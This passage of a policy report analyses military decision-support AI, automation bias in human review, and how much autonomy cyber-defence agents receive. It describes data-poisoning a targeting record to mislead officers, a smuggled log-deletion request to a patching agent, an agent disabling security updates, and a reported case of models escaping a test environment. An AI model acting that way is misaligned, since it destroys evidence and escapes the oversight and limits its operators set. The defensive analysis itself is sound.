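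The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked a model the same question could therefore get very different advice without knowing it. Asking repeatedly would expose the disagreement, but consistent advice is not necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

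The country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than the wording did. The models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies.

Part of the difference between nuclear use in 95% of games and in under 2% of answers comes from counting games instead of decisions. An average game had about 31 decisions, and a 2% chance of nuclear use at each would lead to it in about 47% of games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rules of Payne's game, the hostility that builds up over many turns and the use of different models.

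Neither experiment shows what would happen in a real command. No officer questioned the models' advice, no ally objected, and the models had none of the secret intelligence or special instructions that an armed force might give them. Jensen and colleagues offered only fixed choices, so the models could not ask for more information or negotiate conditions. Developers have since released newer models. Neither study had human players for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six models with MBA students, rather than military commanders, in four crisis simulations.

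Given these results, a headquarters should not let a language model recommend whether to escalate, at least until it has repeatedly tested the exact system it plans to use, with and without a deadline. The model could still summarise reports, although a summary that omits a sign of restraint can also push people towards war.

### Whether rules for weapons should cover advice

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They argue that this gap rests on a mistaken belief that such software leaves human judgement intact, when it narrows the options before anyone starts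 to choose.

Blanchard and Bruun's comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) partly supports each side. Unlike an autonomous weapon, decision-support software needs a person to act on its output, but it also influences what that person pays attention to.

Recent American policy has done more to spread decision support than to limit it. In a January 2026 memorandum, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the Pentagon's AI office authority to make more data available. In March his deputy made Maven a permanent programme with its own place in the budget, and the department has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in 2027. Congress has required a team to develop a standard way of assessing the department's AI models, and this standard could become a safeguard. The laws of war also apply to every strike, whether a person or a machine suggested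 the target.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend the directive to decision support. One named person would be accountable for each attack in which AI helped choose the target, lawyers would review the systems, and the software would keep a readable record of its reasoning. Operators would also have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage.

That last requirement would take a lot of staff time. If 1,000 targets a day each needed a five-minute review at four stages, the reviews would take 333 staff hours a day, or nearly 17 hours for each member of a team of 20. A larger team could complete the reviews, but the army would lose some of the staff savings that made Maven attractive. Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and lacks only the institutional commitment.

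Supporters of these systems say that speed and accuracy save lives. A faster headquarters may destroy a missile launcher before it fires, and better information may reveal civilians whom a tired analyst would miss. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, but a single crash can turn the public against them.

There is much better evidence that AI makes strikes faster than that it makes them more accurate. If Maven allows ten times as many strikes, the share that are mistakes has to fall by 90% to keep the number of mistakes the same. Faster strikes could still save lives by shortening a war, but the war with Iran has lasted nine months. Shabibi examined American operations in Somalia, where Maven's AI arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. The Pentagon keeps secret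 how many strikes used the software, so the analysis cannot show that AI caused more harm either.

Better records would help settle this. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so suppliers don't provide them. The Pentagon could record which strikes relied on AI, investigate a random sample of all strikes and publish the error rates, which would be the defenders' best evidence if they are right.

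### From a cyber attack to a wrong decision

The Minab strike shows that a false record can pass through every stage without an attacker. An intruder could try to produce the same result on purpose.

Suppose a hospital has moved into a former barracks. Staff update the record and add the building to the no-strike list. An intruder with a contractor's stolen password restores the old record, which shows a barracks, and deletes the hospital from the copy of the list that the targeting software uses. Image recognition detects large vehicles outside, which are ambulances and delivery lorries, and the site moves up the target ranking. The estimate of civilian deaths is low because it relies on the same false record. An officer with four minutes to decide sees a military site, military-looking vehicles and little danger to civilians, and approves the strike.

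All three of the officer's reasons to approve depend on the altered record, although they seem separate. Two come from the record, and the third looks convincing only because of it. More data therefore helps only if some of it is independent of that record. The intruder could mislead the officer by altering the record, without having to control a weapon or tamper with the AI model.

An enemy could also use this method to protect its own forces. If it marked a missile launcher as destroyed, the software would drop the launcher from the list and staff would stop looking for it. In a crisis, false radar signals might suggest that an attack was about to begin. A language model that becomes more aggressive under a deadline could then recommend striking first.

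Such attacks are difficult because Maven runs on classified networks, and an intruder would have to know which records matter and alter them without contradicting too many other sources. But a system that draws on 179 data sources depends on many people and computers outside the headquarters. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that corrupted data can affect decisions even when a person remains formally in control.

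The best protection for the hospital would be a no-strike list on a separate system that the targeting software can read but not change. Removing an entry should take two people, and the weapon system should reject any target still on the list. An analyst should confirm each target with at least one source that does not rely on the main database.

A limit on the age of evidence would have been more useful at Minab than a protected list, which would have saved the school only if somebody had put the school on it. The software could show a building as ready to strike only after a person had compared recent pictures of it with older ones, and the commander could set a shorter limit for places where civilians live. This would slow down the first day of a war, when commanders most want speed, but many fixed targets are on target lists for years beforehand, and staff could do much of the checking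 then.

An attack can do damage even if staff discover it in time. Once they find one altered record, they have to suspect the others. If the system has not logged who changed which records, and which recommendations used them, the commander must either stop using the whole target list or carry on with data that nobody trusts.

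## Making human review effective

The officer in the hospital example could have refused to approve the strike, but had four minutes to decide and saw only evidence that rested on one false record. Many organisations rely on someone in this position as the last check on an AI's advice. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that this gives them a false sense of security, because adding a human reviewer does not by itself make a machine safer. A reviewer can accept wrong advice or reject right advice, and measures that reduce one mistake can increase the other.

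### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives examples of both. The British Post Office believed a faulty accounting system over the people who ran its branches, and 736 of them were wrongfully prosecuted. In 2016 a Tesla driver was watching a film when the car's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver died in the crash.

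Asking a person to approve each recommendation does little to catch errors of omission, because when the AI misses something, it produces no recommendation to approve. Somebody has to check what it dismissed. If an AI dismisses 5,000 alerts a week and five of them are real attacks, an analyst who checks 100 of the dismissed alerts at random has only about a 10% chance of finding any of the five.

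People tend to avoid the effort of checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Time pressure also makes human review less reliable, though not always by making reviewers accept more wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the share was above 25% only 67 times. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Experts who were hurried did not abandon right answers more often, but their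 estimates were further from the truth.

Too many alerts have a similar effect. An analyst who receives 400 in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. AI can help by sorting alerts. Mohsin and colleagues report that this reduced the share of false alarms in their tests from 70% to 35%.

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the AI. Someone who sees only the AI's summary can judge whether the advice is plausible but not whether it is correct. The grid operator who followed advice based on a false power limit was in this position.

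Laboratory studies may exaggerate how often professionals make these mistakes. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and had good reason to finish quickly. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs.

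The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting correct advice from a machine. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), false alarms are a common cause. This mistake can be hard to notice because a reviewer who overrules the AI appears to be doing the job carefully.

### The West Point experiment

The most direct evidence on how future officers handle AI advice comes from the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university.

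The public group came from an earlier study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The study found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those who knew a little were prone to automation bias. The bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make some reviewers more prone to the bias.

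Participants in both groups looked at an aircraft and decided from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with some features obscured and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

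The main analysis covers only AI advice in the five easier rounds, because in some harder rounds nobody could have checked the advice by looking at the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of wrong-advice rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |

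The two rates for following wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9% is a share of all the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The 8.3% is a share of only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. These were about half of the total, so the rate roughly doubles. The 8.3% comes from a statistical model of 870 such rounds across both groups, which also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. This second rate is more useful to a commander who wants to know what happens when the AI makes a mistake. Cadets accepted about one wrong recommendation in 12, and the public accepted more than one in six.

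The real rate of aversion is probably much lower than the reported 44.4% of all rounds. If the advice was right in about half of the rounds, that figure would mean cadets rejected nearly nine-tenths of the right advice, which is hard to believe. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so the figure seems to include rounds in which cadets had already given the right answer and agreed with the AI. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that aversion is more common than automation bias.

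Cadets also changed their answers more often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin interpret the cadets' response as well-judged trust. But the "tested" advice was no more likely to be right, so a supplier's exaggerated claims might have swayed the cadets just as much.

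The cadets are not serving officers, and no lives depended on their answers. Fewer than half of those invited took part, in return for a small amount of course credit. The experimenters surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar, though they argue that this familiarity does not affect the ability to recognise an aircraft. The experiment measured only errors of commission, because participants could revise an answer only if they had received advice.

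The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have a good reason to take advice. But cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice after the model adjusted for practice scores. Their training may explain this, or West Point may admit people who are already less likely to follow wrong advice.

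### Vincennes and Patriot

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita contrast two American air-defence systems that work in similar ways. The Navy taught its Aegis crews to rely on human judgement, while the Army taught its Patriot crews to rely on the software, and both approaches ended in disaster.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes what happened on the ship. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that fighter jets also used. A crew member picked up a military identification signal, which may have come from another aircraft, and reported the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The radar data showed the aircraft climbing, but another crew member repeatedly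 reported that it was descending towards the ship. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking the display in front of him. The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision.

Medical specialists who assisted the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people who are sure an attack is coming may reject information that does not fit. The captain's large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so he depended on what others told him.

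This is a less clear case of algorithm aversion than it may seem. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in the official report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. So the crew did not overrule a correct identification, but they did believe their own account over correct altitude data. Crowe thought the altitude report was unlikely to have settled the decision, while the general in charge of Central Command thought it might have been pivotal.

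Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when they shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, notes that these were two of only 11 engagements by American Patriot units. The other nine were successful defences against missiles.

The software mistook the Tornado for a radar-homing missile. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had failed. The crew operating the system had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. According to the UK government's summary of the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

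Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that they could check a second time before firing. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who studied the accidents for the Army, explains why this failed. Radar interference created a false missile on the screen, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired at once and its missile hit the F/A-18 instead. The officer either did not know about the setting or had forgotten it under pressure. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

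The conditions also made false alarms likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft and nine engagements of enemy missiles. Even if the software had misclassified only one flight in 4,500 as a missile, it would have produced about nine false alarms, as many as there were real engagements. Crews had little independent information to tell aircraft from missiles because their connections to other air-defence systems were poor.

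### Security analysts and their AI assistants

Security analysts usually have more than a minute to decide, and in recent studies some of them disagreed with AI quite often. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a large university's security operations centre and built an AI assistant that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts between April and July 2026.

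The analysts kept at least some of the AI's text in 91% of cases, but they kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%. They tended either to accept a draft almost unchanged or to rewrite it. Local knowledge explains some of the disagreements. The AI's verdict was uncertain for 40 alerts, and the analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a networking service that the analysts knew students often use for ordinary purposes, information the AI did not have.

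When the analysts disagreed with the AI, they nearly always favoured less action. They removed its recommended action from 34 reports but never added a stronger one. Judging by the figures, they also accepted all 38 of its "harmless" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but any errors of omission would be among them, and nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's AI agent for sorting emails that staff had reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent improved the accuracy of their verdicts by 77% compared with a control group. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts. These results are encouraging, though they come from the company that sells the agent. They also leave a gap, since the evidence of checking concerns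 "malicious" verdicts, while a wrong "harmless" verdict is more dangerous because it lets an attack through.

### When review is worth its cost

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 30 of the 50 but also rejects 95 of the 950 right ones. Review has then raised the number of mistakes from 50 to 115, because the reviewer missed 20 wrong recommendations and rejected 95 right ones.

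Review can still be worthwhile, because the two kinds of mistake may have very different costs. If W is the cost of a wrong action and R the cost of a wrongful rejection, review pays when

30W > 95R

which means that a wrong action must cost more than about 3.2 times as much as a wrongful rejection. The reviewer's time raises this figure. If a wrongful rejection costs £100 and each review costs £5, a wrong action has to cost more than £483, or 4.8 times as much.

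Suppose an AI recommends disconnecting computers from a hospital's network, and a person reviews each recommendation. Wrongly approving a recommendation disconnects a healthy computer, and wrongly rejecting one leaves an infected computer connected. For an office laptop, leaving the infection to spread is probably worse, so this reviewer would do more harm than good. For the computer that displays intensive-care readings, a needless disconnection could easily be many times worse, so review is worthwhile. The hospital should therefore decide separately for each kind of action whether to require review. Some attacks also move too fast for anyone to approve the response.

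In military targeting, a mistaken strike on a school is much more than 3.2 times as bad as a delayed strike on a depot, so even a mediocre reviewer is worth having. But in some military tasks, people should not intervene. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely.

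The break-even point also changes with the quality of the AI and of the reviewer.

| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Wrong | Wrong ones caught | Right ones rejected | Review pays if a wrong action costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 30 | 95 | 3.2 times a wrongful rejection |
| A more accurate AI, same reviewer | 10 | 6 | 99 | 16.5 times |
| Same AI, reviewer with better evidence | 50 | 40 | 19 | About half |

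Human review becomes harder to justify as an AI becomes more accurate, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct advice to reject by mistake. Reviewers may also get worse at catching the errors that remain. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

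### Which remedies are worth using

Better evidence is probably the most useful remedy. At first, the university's AI assistant reported its search results as text, and analysts used it on only three alerts in more than four weeks. Banstola and colleagues then added screenshots of the original pages, which the language model could not have made up. Analysts used the assistant on 105 alerts over the next two months and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of their reports. This shows that people are more willing to use an AI when they can check its evidence quickly, but not that their decisions improved. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the AI's answer easy to check, but can otherwise increase it.

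A screenshot proves only what a database contained, so serious decisions still need an independent source, such as a telephone call to the substation.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice also reduces over-reliance, and Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, an American research centre, recommends it. It does not fully prevent the problem, because the cadets and the medical experts gave their own answers first and some still switched to wrong ones. It also uses up much of the time the AI saves, so it suits a few important decisions better than hundreds of routine alerts.

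A protected minimum review time would have helped the Tornado crew, because new information was on its way. It helps less when the reviewer has no more information to check. The rule also requires enough staff. If 40 recommendations arrive every hour and each must be reviewed for three minutes, two people have to review continuously. With fewer reviewers, the queue grows until somebody abandons the rule. Waiting can be fatal when a missile is real, so commanders have to decide beforehand which threats are exempt.

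An AI's stated confidence is easy to provide but also easy to misuse. The cadets' response to a meaningless label shows that people may act on stated confidence whether or not it is accurate. An organisation should therefore compare the AI's stated confidence with how often it has been right. If only 70 of 100 recommendations marked "90% confident" turn out to be right, the label is making reviewers' decisions worse. Whoever makes the final decision also needs to see how confident the AI was. In 26 of the 108 university reports, the analyst deleted the AI's expressions of doubt. That may be reasonable if the analyst has resolved the doubt, but a manager reading the report would not know there had been any.

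There are strong reasons to train crews, but the results have been mixed. After the Patriot accidents, the Army taught crews to question the software and added similar incidents to their exercises. Hawley reported in 2017 that such mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script, and that crews did not stay in the job long enough to become expert. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, also found that training remained inadequate for complex engagements. Investigators had criticised the earlier training for teaching "rote drills", which may explain why crews could pass their assessments and still be unprepared.

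Planting deliberate errors in analysts' work addresses this weakness. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot training to include "unbriefed surprises", according to Hawley's 2007 report. A security centre could do the same by adding recommendations it knows are wrong to an analyst's ordinary work, with a safeguard that stops anyone from carrying them out. It should also hide some real attacks among the alerts that the AI marks as harmless, to test whether analysts miss attacks that the AI doesn't flag.

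The test errors have to be realistic and fairly rare. Obvious errors would make reviewers look better than they are, and frequent ones would lead them to distrust an AI that is usually right. A small number of tests also gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 test errors has a measured rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53–67%, so a small team may have to combine several months of results.

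The organisation should also estimate how often reviewers reject correct advice, by investigating a sample of their rejections. It can then put its own figures into the break-even calculation. If review does more harm than good for a type of action, the organisation can give reviewers better evidence, stop using the AI for that action, or let the AI act alone within strict limits.

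## Deciding what a cyber-defence agent may do without approval

Some attacks spread faster than anyone can review a response, so many organisations want a cyber-defence agent to act without approval at least sometimes. Which actions they can safely leave to the agent depends mainly on how much a mistake would disrupt and how quickly someone could undo it.

### Why defenders cannot copy attackers

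An agent that is nearly always right may still be too dangerous for cyber defence, because its mistakes can harm the organisation it protects. Attackers can use much less reliable agents. If an attacker's agent tries to break into 500 organisations and succeeds 1% of the time, it gets into five, and the 495 failures do the attacker little harm. A defender's agent that makes 500 changes to a hospital's network and gets 99% of them right still makes five mistakes, which could cut off the pharmacy or an operating theatre.

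Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made a similar argument in September 2026. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face only technical problems while defenders face only political ones. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's reasons. An attacker soon knows whether an exploit has worked, and automated tools do well with such clear feedback. Defenders often don't get it. If an agent blocks a connection and nothing bad happens, it may have stopped an attack or merely interrupted somebody's work.

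Defenders also have to act on the live systems they are protecting. Chismon's examples are a patch that takes down remote access and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. He writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that shuts down the company's computers and a botched defence that does the same. He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and be accountable for it.

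In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that attackers face limits too. An attacker's agent, he says, may scan the wrong target or leave evidence that leads to an arrest, whereas an engineer whose agent breaks the network risks discipline or a lawsuit. This is a fair point about criminals the police can reach, but it is much weaker for hackers working for a hostile state, which is unlikely to arrest them.

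Defenders can avoid part of the problem by working away from live systems. ITPro reports that the NCSC sees less business risk in using attackers' techniques to test an application before it goes live, so that developers can fix what the tests find. A hospital could let an agent attack a copy of its appointment system all night, because the worst it could do is break the copy. Containing a real intruder is harder because the agent has to act on the network staff are using.

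### Judging how risky an action is

The NCSC's framework judges the risk of automating a defensive action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A hospital could turn these into five questions:

- Reach: how many people and machines would the action affect?
- Impact: what would happen to each of them?
- Criticality: does an essential function depend on them?
- Predictability: how sure is the hospital of what the action will do?
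- Reversibility: how quickly and completely could somebody undo it?

Applying these questions to five common actions gives very different answers.

| Action | Reach | Undoing a mistake | Reasonable starting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an alert | The analysts who read it | Easy, if somebody checks the original | Allow, and check a sample |
| Isolate a laptop | Usually one person | Minutes to reconnect it | Allow for office laptops, with a limit on numbers |
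| Block a web domain | Everyone who uses it | Minutes, once somebody reports the problem | Allow for known malicious domains, with a list of exceptions |
| Isolate a control server | Everything that depends on the server | Reconnecting may be quick, but restarting equipment may take days | Require approval |
| Change code | Every system that runs it | Restoring the old code may not restore damaged data | Let the agent write and test the change, but require approval to install it |

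The NCSC recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. In the lowest-risk tasks, the agent usually advises a person instead of changing a system, though a summary that omits the only sign of an intruder can still do harm.

Blocking a domain often affects more people than isolating a laptop, even though it sounds milder. If the agent blocks a cloud company's domain because one customer hosted malware there, the hospital may lose access to laboratory results hosted there. A machine's location also matters, since a laptop beside an operating table is harder to do without than one in the accounts office.

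An action can be less reversible than it seems, because undoing it does not always undo its effects. An engineer can reconnect a water plant's control server in a minute, but if the pumps stopped when it lost its connection, restarting them safely could take much longer. Faulty code can write wrong doses into patients' records for a week before anyone notices. Restoring the old version stops new errors, but staff still have to find the wrong records. The useful measure of reversibility is therefore the time until the service works properly again, which an organisation can find out only by practising recovery.

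Predictability is the least settled of the five tests. Chismon wants researchers to find ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions really are low risk. An AI might analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route its users connect by, or examine a program to establish every network connection it could make. With that proof, an agent could close the unused routes without cutting anyone off. Logs alone will not provide that proof, because a hospital's emergency link to another site may have carried no traffic since last year's exercise.

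### When acting alone pays

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity, so even an accurate detector can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a hospital's network produces 10,000 events in a day, each on a different machine, and 10 of them are attacks. The detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other events. An agent that isolates every flagged machine would isolate about 10 attacked machines and 100 healthy ones:

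10 × 0.99 = 9.9 attacked machines

9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 healthy machines

Only 9% of the machines the detector isolates are under attack, even though it sounds 99% accurate. That is about ten mistaken isolations for every real attack, so letting the agent act without approval is better than doing nothing only if stopping an attack saves more than those mistakes cost. If a mistake costs £50 of lost work on an office laptop, each stopped attack has to save just over £500, which it probably does. If wrongly isolating a control server costs £100,000, each stopped attack has to save about £1 million.

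The result changes a great deal with the number of attacks and the rate of false alarms.

| Out of 10,000 events | Attacked machines isolated | Healthy machines isolated | A stopped attack must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9.9 | 99.9 | 10 mistakes |
| Only one attack | 1 | 100 | 101 mistakes |
| False alarms cut to 0.1% | 9.9 | 10 | 1 mistake |
| Tripwire that catches half the attacks | 5 | 1 | 0.2 of a mistake |

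The tripwire in the last row is a fake password or file placed where no legitimate user would go. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC recommended such traps in November 2026, partly because they give early warning of attacks by AI agents and waste those agents' time. The figures for the tripwire are invented, but they show why a detector that misses half of all attacks may be a better trigger for automatic action than one that catches nearly all of them. The hospital could let the agent act without approval when something touches the tripwire, and send all other alerts to an analyst.

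The usual alternative to letting the agent act alone is to wait for an analyst, so acting alone helps only when an attack would do more damage during the wait. Suppose an analyst would examine each flagged machine within 15 minutes and always reach the right answer, but two of the ten attacks would spread in that time. The agent would then do better than the analyst in only those two attacks, and it would make 100 mistaken isolations that the analyst would have avoided. Letting it act alone is justified only if stopping each of those two attacks from spreading is worth about 50 mistaken isolations.

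The hospital can get most of the benefit of both by isolating the machine at once and having an analyst check it within 15 minutes. If each of the 100 mistaken isolations lasts an eight-hour working day, staff lose 800 hours of computer use, compared with 25 hours if each lasts 15 minutes. Checking about 110 machines at five minutes each takes about nine hours, which is more than one analyst's full shift.

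These averages assume that mistakes are spread across the day. A faulty update to the detector could make every machine look infected, and the agent would then isolate all of them within seconds. Limiting the agent to isolating, say, ten office laptops an hour would contain that error. But an attacker could set off ten false alarms and then attack an eleventh machine, so the agent should call an analyst as soon as it reaches its limit.

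The hospital also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. An office laptop can stay isolated until morning. For a server that supports patient care, it may be safer to end the isolation automatically unless somebody confirms it, even though this could let an intruder back in.

### Limiting what an agent is able to do

A rule against isolating control servers is of little use if the agent is technically able to break it. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published joint guidance on AI agents. The guidance divides the risks into five categories.

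| Risk | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and approves payments with the agent's wide access | Give the agent only the permissions its task needs, and end them with the task |
| Design and configuration | An agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up | Check identity and permission again for every request |
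| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts | Set firm prohibitions that the agent cannot override |
| Structural | One agent makes something up, and others accept it and act on it | Separate the agents and check what passes between them |
| Accountability | Several agents together make a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one erred | Keep a single record of their actions and name a person responsible |

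A scenario in the guidance shows how these safeguards work together. A company has an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on the company's computers. A dishonest employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that might have shown what the employee had been doing.

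Limiting the agent's access is more reliable than training it to refuse suspicious requests, though such training might help. The company could allow it to change only the software that needs the patch, and only until the installation ends. The agent would have its own digital identity, so investigators could distinguish its actions from an engineer's. A separate program would check that the employee was entitled to ask for the patch. The agent would have no write access to the logs, and a person would have to approve any request to delete them.

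The guidance also says that people should decide in advance which actions need approval, and that an agent should never be able to change its own permissions. It recommends approval for actions where mistakes have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Organisations should be able to return an agent to an earlier version if it starts to behave unpredictably. They should also begin with little autonomy and expand it only when the results justify doing so.

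Some of these recommendations need care in cyber defence. For actions with moderate stakes, the guidance suggests having several agents agree before one acts. This adds little protection if the agents run on the same model and make the same mistakes, as with the grid operators that shared a model. The guidance also recommends that agents stop and consult a person when they are uncertain. This is sensible for an agent that pays invoices, but a defensive agent that waits gives an intruder more time to act.

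The guidance contains more than 100 recommendations, which is a lot for a small water company. Limiting the agent's permissions is probably the best place to start, because it reduces the damage whether the cause is an attacker, a badly worded request or a fault in the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC gave similar advice in August, warning organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model.

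According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the August advice was to run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that controls what they can reach, and to be able to "pull the plug" immediately. But stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. If it has isolated 40 machines by mistake, they stay isolated after somebody switches it off. The hospital needs a way to release them that works without the agent, and someone on the night shift who is authorised to use it.

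### Australia's advice to defenders

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the intelligence agency that includes the ACSC, issued further advice on 24 July 2026, after OpenAI models had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. It still described AI agents as a potentially "powerful force multiplier" for defenders and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with clearly defined, lower-risk tasks. It said organisations should be able to watch an agent while it works, interrupt it and, where necessary, reverse its actions.

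The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* gives more specific rules. An agent may act alone only if the action is "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and a person should approve any action that has a high impact or changes a system's state. Yet the document also suggests that AI could run several response playbooks at once "at machine speed" during a surge of attacks, with people overseeing the high-impact decisions.

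These rules conflict over an ordinary laptop. Isolating it is narrow and reversible, so an organisation could approve it in advance, but it also changes the state of the machine, which calls for a person's approval. One solution is to approve a class of actions beforehand, as Krell also recommends. The hospital's managers might authorise the agent to isolate any laptop on a list of 600 office machines, for up to an hour, after a tripwire alert. A person would then have approved the action, but without seeing the particular case.

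When managers approve actions in advance, instead of the agent asking an analyst at three in the morning, they can consult the wards and test the reversal before they decide. However, these approvals can become outdated. If somebody moves one of the 600 laptops to intensive care, the approval will still cover it until somebody updates the list. Krell therefore wants every machine to have a clear owner, as well as automatic checks before the agent acts and a tested way to reverse the change.

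### Britain's plan for a national Cyber Shield

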